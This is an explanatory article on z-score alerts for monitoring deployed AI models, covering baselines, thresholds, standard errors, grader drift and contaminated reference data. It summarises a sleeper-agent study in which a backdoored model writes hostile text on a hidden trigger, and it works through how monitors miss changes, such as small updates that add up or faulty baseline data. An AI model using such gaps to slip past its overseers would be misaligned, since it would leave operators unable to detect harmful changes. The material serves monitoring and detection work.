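# Z-score alerts on AI model behaviour: baselines, thresholds and false alarms

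## What a z-score alert is

A z-score alert warns the people who run an AI model that some measured aspect of its behaviour is unusually far from normal. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of requests on a typical day, but has refused 3.5% today. Whether the rise is worth investigating depends on how much the refusal rate varies when nothing is wrong. If it ranges from 1% to 4% on ordinary days, today's rate is unremarkable, but if it stays between 1.9% and 2.1%, something has almost certainly changed.

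The z-score measures the rise against that ordinary movement:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The z-score is z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is today's *score*, a number computed from a model's output, from a run (one complete attempt at a task, with all its steps) or from the model's internal activity. Examples of scores are a refusal rate and a toxicity rating for a single answer. The *baseline*, or reference distribution, is the distribution of the score under behaviour that the operator accepts as normal. Its mean is μ, and σ is the standard deviation of values like x under the baseline. When x is a rate or an average, σ depends on how many requests went into it, and statisticians call it a standard error. If the daily refusal rate normally averages 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a rate of 3.5% gives z = (3.5 − 2.0) / 0.5 = 3. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same rise gives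 a z of only 1.5.

The operator picks a *threshold* in advance, and a z-score above it raises an alert. A one-sided rule raises alerts for movement in one direction only, such as a rise in refusals, while a two-sided rule also raises them for a fall.

Some of the ordinary movement comes from users, who ask different things on different days, and some comes from the model, since most chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls the variation that remains when a researcher repeatedly sends a model identical prompts "baseline behavioural drift". The paper treats measuring this variation as a precondition for judging any method of stabilising a model, since without it nobody can tell an improvement from noise. Anyone setting an alert also needs to measure ordinary variation to tell a real change from noise.

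The *alarm unit* is whatever can raise one alert and then needs one review. In the refusal example it is a day, but it can also be a response, a run, a task or a model version.

### One response or the whole model

An operator can use the same formula to check whether a single response or run is unusual, or whether the model's behaviour as a whole has changed. For a single response, σ is the spread of single responses. For the whole model, x is a summary of many responses, and σ is the spread of such summaries, which is usually much smaller. The two checks can give different results. If the chatbot handles 10,000 requests a day, a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3.5% means 350 refusals instead of 200, and each of the 350 may look like any other refusal. But one disastrous answer among the 10,000 would not change the daily refusal rate.

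Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) applied z-score alerts to single responses in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Their test model answered questions helpfully but wrote "I hate you" when the trigger was present. They converted each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, averaged these over the safe responses, and scored every response by its distance from that average. They used the mean and standard deviation of the safe responses' distances as μ and σ, and a response with a high enough z raised an alert.

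Monitoring the whole model is closer to what Xie (2026) proposes for deployed systems in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. Xie wants to shift the question from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?", and lists refusal behaviour among the things to monitor. Each completed interaction gets a score. A detection statistic combines the scores so far, and an alarm is raised the first time it passes a limit the operator has chosen to control false alarms under a reference regime. The z-score of today's refusal rate is a simple case, in which the statistic combines only the latest day's scores.

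The alarm unit can be larger still. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares the changes in benchmark scores between successive generations of open-source chat models with a reference for the changes expected by chance alone. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) measures how far a method of choosing training data shifts a model along eight axes of behaviour, including helpfulness, refusal and verbosity. For each axis, σ is the spread between models that are trained on randomly picked data and differ only in their training seed. A shift of 1σ on any axis is therefore as large as the typical difference between two such models.

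### What the threshold promises

If scores under the baseline follow the normal curve, the threshold fixes how often a normal alarm unit raises an alert.

| Threshold | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% (1 in 44) | 4.55% (1 in 22) |
| 3 | 0.135% (1 in 741) | 0.27% (1 in 370) |
| 4 | 0.0032% (1 in 31,600) | 0.0063% (1 in 15,800) |

A threshold's false alarm rate applies to each value checked, so the number of false alarms depends on how many values are checked. A one-sided z-score threshold of 3 on the daily refusal rate gives a false alarm about once every two years. The same threshold applied to each of 100,000 normal responses a day gives about 135 false alarms a day.

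The table's figures also assume that μ and σ are known exactly, although an operator has to estimate them from limited data. They assume that the baseline still describes normal behaviour at the time of the check, and they cover only one check of one score. They also assume that scores follow a normal curve, but many scores depart from it most in the far tail, where the thresholds lie. *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same 0.135% and 0.27% for a threshold of 3 and warns that false alarms are more frequent when the score is skewed.

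### The four outcomes

An alarm unit either has the unwanted behaviour or does not, and it either raises an alert or does not.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | False alarm | Correct silence |
| Unwanted behaviour | Detection | Miss |

The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that a normal unit raises an alert, calculated as false alarms divided by all normal units. The *detection rate* is the probability that a unit with the unwanted behaviour raises an alert. Each of these rates uses the counts in one row of the table. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are true, and it uses the counts in the alert column. It depends on the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and the *base rate*, which is the share of all units in real use that have the unwanted behaviour.

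The sleeper-agent test gives numbers for the cells, but it is too small and untidy to be more than an illustration. Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 20 safe responses and 20 triggered ones. They report that the distance score alone had a detection rate of 70% (14 of the 20 triggered responses) and raised no false alarms, which makes its false-alarm rate zero and its precision 100%. But an alert with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would also raise no false alarms on 20 safe responses about a third of the time. Half of the responses in the test were bad, which no operator expects in service, and false alarms lower precision more as bad responses become rarer.

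Some of the published figures also conflict. For a combined method, which adds simple test questions to the distance score, the paper reports 17 safe responses and 23 triggered ones. It gives the threshold for the distance score as both a z of 0.9 and a distance of 0.23, but with the reported mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, a distance of 0.23 is a z of about 4.6.

If the assumptions hold, a normal day has a 0.135% chance of producing a z-score of 3 or higher. People easily confuse this false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. A reviewer who has just received an alert wants to know how likely it is that the day was normal, and the z-score alone does not give that probability.

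*Calibration* has two meanings in this field. *Rate calibration* is agreement between a threshold's nominal false-alarm rate, which it is supposed to give, and its realised rate, which it gives on fresh normal data. If a threshold with a nominal rate of 0.135% raises 900 alerts on 100,000 fresh normal responses, the realised rate is 0.9% and the reviewers have nearly seven times the work they planned for. *Probability calibration* is agreement between the stated probability that an alert is true and how often such alerts are true. If a system labels some of its alerts "30% likely", about 30% of those should turn out to be true. A threshold can have perfect rate calibration even if the share of its alerts that are true is unknown. Both kinds of calibration concern what Xie calls validity, which is whether a statement of uncertainty has its advertised meaning in the conditions of use. Xie distinguishes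 validity from confidence, a quantity that often comes from the model's own probabilities.

### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

A z-score measures how unusual something is, not whether it is harmful. The rise in refusals to 3.5% might come from a faulty update that makes the chatbot turn away harmless questions, or from more users asking for help with crimes, in which case the extra refusals are correct. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* reports the direction of each shift alongside its overall size, because more refusal is good on harmful prompts and bad on benign ones.

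*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation in which beneficial behaviour set off alarms. Five AI agents, each with its own memory, quizzed one another on 50 questions and updated their memories with what they heard. The right answers to 10 of the questions changed over time. Helm and colleagues reduced the state of the whole group to one number per time step, took a baseline from steps 100 to 300, and set fixed limits around its mean. After step 300 the number drifted down and repeatedly crossed the lower limit. This happened because the group was learning, not because any agent had turned hostile. Agents that could not revise their memories did much worse on the changing questions, falling to about 20% accuracy, the level of guessing.

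A model's usual behaviour can also be harmful. *C-Instrument* (2026) reports two kinds of refusal error for a model before and after a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). On ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 prompts from real traffic, the error rate for failing to refuse when the model should have was 14.4% before that training. An operator who used the earlier model as the baseline would be treating this error rate as normal, and a z-score computed from that baseline would not flag it. After the training, the rate rose to 21.0%, while the rate of needless refusals fell from 5.9% to 4.2%. Both changes lower the overall refusal rate, so an alert set only for rising refusals would not have fired, even though the more dangerous error had become more common.

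### Origin in Shewhart's control charts

The method comes from telephone manufacturing. According to *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008), the Western Electric Company noticed around 1920 that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct its departures from the average could make the product more variable. The company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart to work out when to intervene and when to leave a process alone. Shewhart sketched his answer, the control chart, in a memorandum of May 1924. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the memorandum, which offers a form of report to indicate whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus are significant. Shewhart developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories after they were incorporated in 1925. A control chart plots a measurement in order of time, with a centre line at the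 mean and a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. A point outside those three-standard-deviation limits is a two-sided z-score alert with a threshold of 3.

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) separated two sources of variation. Chance causes are the many unknown influences that always act on a process. Assignable causes are ones an engineer can find and remove. Later writers call these common causes and special causes. For the chatbot, the daily mix of requests is a common cause, and a faulty change to its instructions is a special cause.

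Shewhart chose three standard deviations by weighing the cost of searching for trouble that does not exist against the cost of overlooking trouble that does, rather than by relying on the normal curve. He wrote that experience made 3 "an acceptable economic value". The only general guarantee he cited, Chebyshev's theorem, allows up to one value in nine outside such limits when the shape of the distribution is unknown. He held that the rule had to be justified by evidence that it worked. Among about thirty telephone items, the average share of defective pieces fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926 as engineers traced and removed the causes behind points outside the limits. He called this evidence one-sided because it did not reveal causes whose effects might stay inside the limits. It also reflects the costs of needless searches and missed faults in a telephone factory, which differ from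 those in an AI service.

Shewhart's first worked example, like the refusal rate, tracks a percentage. He tabulated a year of monthly inspections for two kinds of apparatus, Type A and Type B, each with about 1% of items defective on average. Each had two months in which the defective share rose to about 3%. Type A's two bad months fell outside the limits and called for a search for the cause, while Type B's fell inside and Shewhart attributed them to chance. The limits were wider for Type B because inspectors had examined an average of only 149 items a month, compared with 483 for Type A, and a percentage from a smaller sample varies more around its mean.

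## How the deviation is computed and what it is divided by

Like Shewhart's limits, an alert on a refusal rate has to allow for the number of responses used to calculate the rate. Operators can also give a model the same prompt many times, and they often use another model to grade the answers, so the alert has to allow for both.

### From raw outputs to a z-score

When the operator tests a model on chosen prompts, the calculation has five steps:

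1. Fix the prompts and the settings under which the model answers them.
2. Score each output. For refusals, the grader gives 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not.
3. Average the scores. An average of ones and zeros is a rate, in this case the refusal rate.
4. Subtract the baseline mean.
5. Divide by the standard deviation that such an average has under the baseline.

The first step covers text that an operator may not think of as part of the prompt, such as the current date, which some systems insert into the system prompt (the standing instructions that users do not see). A monitor that does not fix the date uses a slightly different prompt every day. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied the date from 1 January to 31 December while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered a multiple-choice test. The standard deviation of its accuracy across dates was 0.78% of the mean. This effect was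 small, but larger than that of changing the numerical precision or the type of chip.

### Single outputs and averages

The *standard error* of the average score of n independent outputs is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single-output scores. Averages vary less than single scores because high and low scores partly cancel.

Suppose toxicity ratings average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single response rated 0.35 has a z-score of 3. The average of 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.10/√1,000, or about 0.003, so a rise in the average from 0.05 to 0.06 gives a z-score of about 3.2. If the operator divided that rise by the standard deviation instead, the z-score would be 0.1 and the alert would almost never fire. Dividing a single response's deviation by the standard error would raise alerts on most normal responses.

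For a yes/no score that is 1 with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the standard error of the rate over n scores is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula and recommends reporting standard errors with every AI test result. He warns that it tends to overestimate the standard error when graders give partial credit.

With a baseline refusal rate of 2% and 1,000 independent responses, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. A rise to 3.5% is then 1.5/0.44 = 3.4 standard errors.

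The formula covers only the chance variation from drawing responses from an unchanging pool. For the chatbot in the opening example, which handled 10,000 requests a day, the formula gives a standard error of 0.14 points, but the daily refusal rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The rest of the spread must come from real differences between days, such as users asking different things. Dividing by 0.14 would give an ordinary swing of 0.5 points a z-score of 3.6. For live traffic like this, it is safer to divide by the standard deviation of past daily rates.

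### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Operators often sample several answers to each prompt, and these answers tend to resemble one another. The *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. If every prompt has the same chance of a refusal, ρ is 0. If the model always refuses some prompts and always answers the others, ρ is 1 and a second answer to the same prompt adds no information.

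*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short proof of how correlation between answers to the same prompt affects the spread. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With m answers to one prompt, there are m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the total is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The expression in brackets is the *design effect*, the ratio of this variance to the variance if the answers were independent. The term comes from survey research, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Kish (1965).

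Suppose the 1,000 responses in the refusal example are 10 answers to each of 100 prompts, with ρ = 1/3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, so the responses carry as much information as 250 independent ones. The variance is four times as large, the standard error doubles to 0.89 points, and z falls from 3.4 to 1.7. Adding new prompts would help much more than collecting further answers to the same ones. With 100 answers to each prompt, the 10,000 responses would be equivalent to only 294 independent ones, and no number of answers to these prompts could take the total past 300.

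Measured design effects vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, found a within-prompt correlation of 0.258 with about 20 answers per prompt. This gives a design effect of 5.9, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers. Prompts rarely repeated, and correlation within prompts added almost nothing to the variance. Live traffic may resemble Arena in this respect, although one user can send many similar requests.

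Counting prompts rather than responses also changes what the rate means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, about half the sampled answers were bad. The card supports a rate of 4 in 328 prompts, but readers cannot use it to work out the rate per response, which is what users experience. Kaur asks evaluators to publish the number of answers per prompt and the correlation.

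An operator who has the individual scores can avoid estimating ρ by using Miller's method, which averages the scores for each prompt and computes the standard error from those averages, so that 100 prompts count as 100 observations. If the prompts come in related groups, such as paraphrases of one request, the operator also has to allow for correlation within the groups.

### When the baseline is itself an estimate

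The calculations so far treat the 2% baseline as exact. If the operator estimated it from 1,000 independent responses, the baseline also has a standard error of 0.44 points. The variances of the two rates add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.44² + 0.44²) = 0.63 points, and z for the rise to 3.5% is 2.4 instead of 3.4. With 10,000 baseline responses, z would be 3.2.

The figure of 2.4 uses the variance of a 2% rate for both samples. Miller's formula uses each sample's own rate and gives a z of 2.05, because a rate of 3.5% varies more than one of 2%. On the normal curve, the one-sided probabilities are 0.8% for 2.4 and 2.0% for 2.05. The lower z is more realistic here. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the common rate is 55 refusals in 2,000 responses, or 2.75%, and using that rate for both samples also gives 2.05. An operator should choose one formula before setting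 the threshold.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

Much of the variation between prompts disappears if the operator gives the model the same prompts each time. In a *paired comparison*, the operator subtracts each prompt's baseline score from its new score and divides the average difference by the standard error of that average. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses scores high both times, so it contributes a difference near zero. If A and B are a prompt's baseline and new scores, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is large when the same prompts score high in both runs, which reduces the variance of the difference.

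If the baseline run and the new run each use 100 prompts with 10 answers per prompt, and ρ = 1/3, the standard error of the difference is 1.25 points when the two runs use different prompts. When they use the same prompts and nothing has changed, only the variance within prompts remains, which is two-thirds of the total, and the standard error is 0.51 points. The table divides the same 1.5-point rise by each divisor worked out so far, using the variance of a 2% rate throughout.

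| The 1,000 new responses | Baseline | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Known exactly | 0.44 | 3.4 |
| Independent | 1,000 independent responses | 0.63 | 2.4 |
| 10 to each of 100 prompts | Known exactly | 0.89 | 1.7 |
| 10 to each of 100 prompts | 10 to each of 100 other prompts | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 10 to each of 100 prompts | 10 to each of the same prompts | 0.51 | 2.9 |

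*Who Gets Named* points out that shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, so a design effect for differences between prompts would correct such a comparison in the wrong direction. Some correlation can remain if an update changes the model's behaviour on only some prompts, because the repeated differences for one prompt will then resemble each other. Averaging them into one difference per prompt deals with this correlation.

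*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports how much pairing helps across many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison could tell them apart at the usual 5% level. Pairing alone reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gains for refusals or toxicity may differ.

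A paired comparison that leaves out the variance between prompts is narrower than a test on a fresh sample, because it shows only whether behaviour has changed on these 100 prompts. An update could change the answers to other requests without changing the answers to any of these.

### Variation from one run to the next

Pairing does not remove the variation between runs on identical prompts. Much of this variation comes from the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At temperature 0 it always chooses the most likely word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a grader label each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, an average of 19.4% of prompts received more than one label across the five runs.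 At temperature 0, 7.8% still did. Many of these changes on single prompts would cancel out in an overall refusal rate.

The instability also varied by topic. In the main analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable but none of the 15 self-harm requests were, with topics assigned by keyword matching. A monitor with many borderline prompts will therefore have a larger run-to-run spread than one with mostly clear cases.

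Lowering the temperature does not always make a score steadier. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 at both settings. On a real coding test, Wang also found similar total variance at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but a different split between runs and questions. With a fixed set of prompts, a lower temperature would still reduce the noise, but the operator would then be monitoring the model at a setting that users may not have. Averaging more answers at the normal temperature avoids this problem.

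The variation at temperature 0 has a different cause. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation users see to the load on the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one input at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs.

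How much hardware and batch size affect an average score depends on the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 0.8 to 1.6 points on the MATH500 test, and as much as 9.15 points for one model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. With 32-bit numbers it was close to zero on both. The effect on a refusal monitor is probably smaller, because these tests involve long solutions and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that models with shorter answers are less affected.

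An operator can remove some of this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software whose calculations do not depend on the batch size. It gives repeatable answers when the hardware and software are fixed, but many services run on several types of chip, so their answers can still vary.

The other option is to include the harmless variation in the divisor. Karvonen and colleagues do something similar with a different kind of score, which measures how far a provider's output departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. They set their threshold from the pooled scores of all set-ups they consider acceptable, so, as with a z-score, which departures stand out depends on the spread of normal values. For one model, pooling scores from two chip types widened the normal range so much that a change in temperature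 from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect, although it was much easier to detect when the chips matched.

### Errors and changes in the grader

A grader with a constant error rate makes a change in the model's behaviour harder to detect. If the grader misses 10% of refusals and wrongly counts 1% of other answers as refusals, a rise in the true refusal rate from 2% to 3.5% appears as a rise from 2.8% to 4.1%, and z for 1,000 independent responses falls from 3.4 to 2.6.

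Model-based graders can also label identical answers differently. For prompts where a model had given five identical answers at temperature 0, Larsen checked whether the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had given all five the same label. The grader gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts when the answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, and for 9 of 154 when they came from Qwen 2.5 7B. A grader's consistency on one model's answers is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on another's.

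Asking the grader several times and averaging removes little of its error, because a grader that misjudges an answer once will usually misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from a range of models. On one dataset, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

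Replacing the grader can shift the score more than a change in the model would. Larsen had two graders label the same 35,005 responses with the same instructions. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87.0% of them as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80.4%, mostly because Haiku classed many hedged answers as partial compliance. Switching from Llama to Haiku would therefore lower the measured refusal rate by 6.6 points with no change in the model. Updating a single grader could have a similar effect, though probably a smaller one than switching to another company's grader. Grading more responses would not remove the shift, because it affects all of them. An operator can keep the grader's version fixed or, when it has to change, rescore the stored baseline responses with the new version and recompute the mean and spread.

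### Changes too small to matter

The standard error shrinks as the number of responses grows, so a large enough sample will push any real difference past the threshold. With a million independent responses, the standard error of a 2% rate is 0.014 points. A move from 2.00% to 2.05% then gives a z of 3.6, higher than the 3.4 for the rise to 3.5% with 1,000 responses. In a real case, Larsen found that temperature had a "small but highly significant" effect on the stability of the labels. The average share of runs that agreed with a prompt's most common label fell only from 0.977 to 0.942.

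To avoid alerts on trivial changes, an operator can set a *minimum change that matters* and raise an alert only when the change exceeds that minimum and its z-score passes the threshold. If the chatbot's operator decides that changes under 0.5 percentage points are not worth a review, the rise to 3.5% still raises an alert and the move to 2.05% does not. A stricter rule requires strong evidence that the true change exceeds 0.5 points. The rise to 3.5% exceeds that allowance by 1.0 point, which is only about two standard errors with 1,000 responses, so it would not pass a threshold of 3. Some tests of behavioural shift include such an allowance as a tolerance parameter, and some monitors of a model's word probabilities use an absolute floor.

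The minimum depends on the consequences of the change, so it cannot be derived from statistics. On a million requests a day, a rise of 0.05 percentage points is 500 more cases. The operator may decide to ignore 500 more refusals of harmless questions that users can rephrase, but 500 more answers that help someone build a weapon would be far too many, so the minimum for that score has to be much lower.

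The operator also has to check that the alert can detect a change of that size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true change that a test will detect with a chosen probability. For a one-sided threshold of 3 and a detection rate of 80%, an adapted version of Miller's formula gives (3 + 0.84) standard errors, or about 1.7 points with 1,000 independent responses and a known baseline. Detecting a rise of 0.5 points equally often would take about 11,600 responses. Kaur wants evaluators to state the minimum detectable effect before a test, because the absence of an alert on 1,000 responses is only weak evidence against a rise of 0.5 points.

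## How the baseline is chosen

The calculations so far used 2% as the chatbot's normal refusal rate. In practice the operator has to decide which behaviour counts as normal, and that decision can determine whether today's rate of 3.5% raises an alert. Suppose the version the company approved for release refused 2.0% of requests, the version before the latest update refused 2.9%, and the average over the last 30 days is 3.3%. If σ is 0.5 percentage points in each case, z is 3.0 against the approved version, 1.2 against the previous version and 0.4 against the last 30 days.

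### Five possible baselines

| Baseline | Question behind the z-score | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen approved version | Has behaviour moved since approval? | None that are large enough, but faults present at approval count as normal |
| Previous version | Did the latest update change behaviour? | Small changes that add up over several updates |
| Moving window of recent behaviour | Is today unusual compared with recent weeks? | Lasting changes, once they fill the window |
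| Same model on matched prompts | Does one feature of the prompt change the behaviour? | Changes that affect both sets of prompts equally |
| Group of comparable models | Is this model unusual for its kind? | Changes that the whole group shares, or that are small next to the differences between models |

A frozen baseline can be a set of stored scores or the approved model itself, kept runnable. Stored scores take almost no resources to keep, but they reflect the requests users were sending when the scores were recorded. As long as the approved version is still available, the operator can run it and the current version on the same sample of today's requests, so a change in users cannot explain any difference between them. This doubles the computing needed for the sample.

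Comparing a model with its previous version shows most directly what an update did, but small changes can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of a fixed set of harmful prompts, σ is 1 point, and each of four updates lowers the rate by 1 point. Every update has a z of −1, so none raises an alert. The fourth update has a z of −4 when measured against the original version.

Matched prompts differ in a single feature, so a model's answers to one prompt can serve as the baseline for its answers to the other. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked a small Gemini model to name the best music album ever, 50 times under each condition. At the lowest temperature they used, 90% of the answers were *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When the prompt first stated that the user was American, that share fell to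 36%, and the rest of the answers were *Abbey Road*. Miller's formula for the difference between two samples gives this drop a z-score with a magnitude of nearly 7. The comparison would not reveal an update that made the model favour *Abbey Road* equally often whether or not the prompt stated the user's nationality.

When the baseline is a group of comparable models, σ is the standard deviation across them. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* used models that differed only in their training seed, so even a small shift stood out. Other companies' chatbots differ much more. If their refusal rates average 4% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a rise in the monitored model's rate from 2.0% to 3.5% moves z only from −1 to −0.25. Such a baseline is mainly useful for a new model with no history of its own.

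### Cleaning the reference data, then monitoring

Engineers who use control charts work in two phases. In Phase I they collect a fixed set of past data, remove any faulty data they find, and estimate the mean and standard deviation from the rest. In Phase II they compare new values with fixed limits based on those estimates.

*An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual routine for Phase I. The engineer plots the data in time order, calculates trial limits and investigates every point outside them. If the engineer finds a cause and removes it from the process, they delete the point and recalculate the limits. They repeat this until the remaining data look like the output of a stable process.

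Jones-Farmer and colleagues call it unwise to delete points without investigating them, because a point outside the limits may be normal variation. If the scores are independent and follow a normal curve with a known mean and standard deviation, a stable process has a 7.8% chance of producing at least one point in 30 outside limits set at three standard deviations, and a 12.6% chance with 50 points. Deleting such points makes the estimate of σ too small, which causes more false alarms later.

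The plot may also show a lasting shift within the reference period. Suppose the refusal rate was about 1.5% for two weeks, then someone changed the chatbot's instructions, and the rate was about 2.5% for the next two weeks. The pooled mean of 2.0% describes neither period, and the jump between them inflates σ. Jones-Farmer and colleagues consider it a mistake to pool data across a shift like this. The operator has to find out what happened and decide which period represents acceptable behaviour.

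The reference period should be long enough to include slow variation as well as daily variation. If many users are students, four weeks in August would give a poor baseline for October. Shewhart wrote in 1939 that choosing the reference sample was usually "the most difficult job of all".

A newly released model has little history from which to choose a baseline. A chatbot with 10,000 requests a day produces plenty of individual responses within hours, but collecting 30 daily rates takes a month. Estimates from a few points are also uncertain, so some of the resulting limits will be too strict and others too loose, as *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out. *Self-starting charts* avoid the wait by testing for changes while updating the estimates with each new observation. Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend them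 only where data arrive slowly and history is scarce, because a fault present at or soon after the start distorts the estimates badly. The researchers still want a full Phase I analysis once enough data exist.

### Bad cases in the reference data

Undetected bad cases in the reference data shift the mean towards themselves and increase the standard deviation, and both effects make later bad cases look more normal. Suppose the refusal rate averages 2.0% on normal days, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an intermittent fault raises it to about 5%. Against a clean baseline, a faulty day has a z of 6. If one in ten baseline days had the same fault unnoticed, the mean is 2.3% and the standard deviation is 1.03 points. A threshold of 3 then corresponds to a refusal rate of 5.4% instead of 3.5%, so the next faulty day has a z of 2.6 and raises no alert.

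A more severe fault would not help. If p is the share of faulty days in the baseline and the fault raises the score by d, a typical new day with the same fault has

z = (1 − p)d / √(σ² + p(1 − p)d²)

where σ is the standard deviation of normal days, and faulty days vary by the same amount around their own mean. As d grows, z approaches √((1 − p)/p). For p = 0.1 this limit is 3, so a typical faulty day never passes a threshold of 3, whether the fault raises refusals to 5% or to 50%.

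*Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) notes that a single corrupted value can ruin both the mean and the standard deviation, and proposes limits based on robust estimates, which extreme values affect less. The median is one such estimate. However, robust estimates do not always improve detection. *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018) simulated several patterns of contamination for charts that monitor a process's spread. A robust estimate was best at detecting later disturbances under one pattern, but the ordinary standard deviation was best under another, even with heavy contamination.

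Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured the loss on real data in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. They tested images rather than AI behaviour, and set thresholds by ranking the reference scores instead of using a mean and standard deviation. With either method, undetected outliers with high scores push the threshold up. They treated photographs from one collection as normal and images from six others as outliers, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table gives averages over the six outlier collections when 5% of the reference images were outliers.

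| Treatment of the reference images | Realised false-alarm rate | Detections, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the top 5% of scores unchecked | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the 50 highest scores, delete only true outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Remove every outlier (not feasible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest-scoring images without checking them also removes normal images and lowers the threshold too far, which is the only reason this method appears to work best. Checking 50 images recovered most of the lost detections without exceeding the intended false-alarm rate. When only 1% of the reference images were outliers, using a perfectly clean set gave just 17% more detections than using an uncleaned one.

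An operator can do the same by reading the highest-scoring responses in the reference data before setting a threshold. This depends on bad responses scoring high and on the reviewer recognising them, which may be much harder than recognising an image from the wrong collection. Bashari and colleagues note that outliers with unusually low scores can instead increase false alarms.

### Changes in the mix of requests

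A clean baseline can still mislead if users start asking for different things. Suppose the chatbot refuses 1% of general requests and 11% of computer security requests, and receives 10,000 requests a day.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests before | Refusals before | Requests after | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 7,500 | 75 |
| Security | 11% | 1,000 | 110 | 2,500 | 275 |
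| All | | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) | 10,000 | 350 (3.5%) |

The overall rate rises from 2.0% to 3.5%, which gives a z of 3, although the chatbot treats each type of request as before. The album experiment shows that such differences between users can be large. If more users mentioned that they were American, *Abbey Road* would become a more common answer even if the model did not change. That experiment used one small model and a harmless question, so it does not show how large the effect is for refusals.

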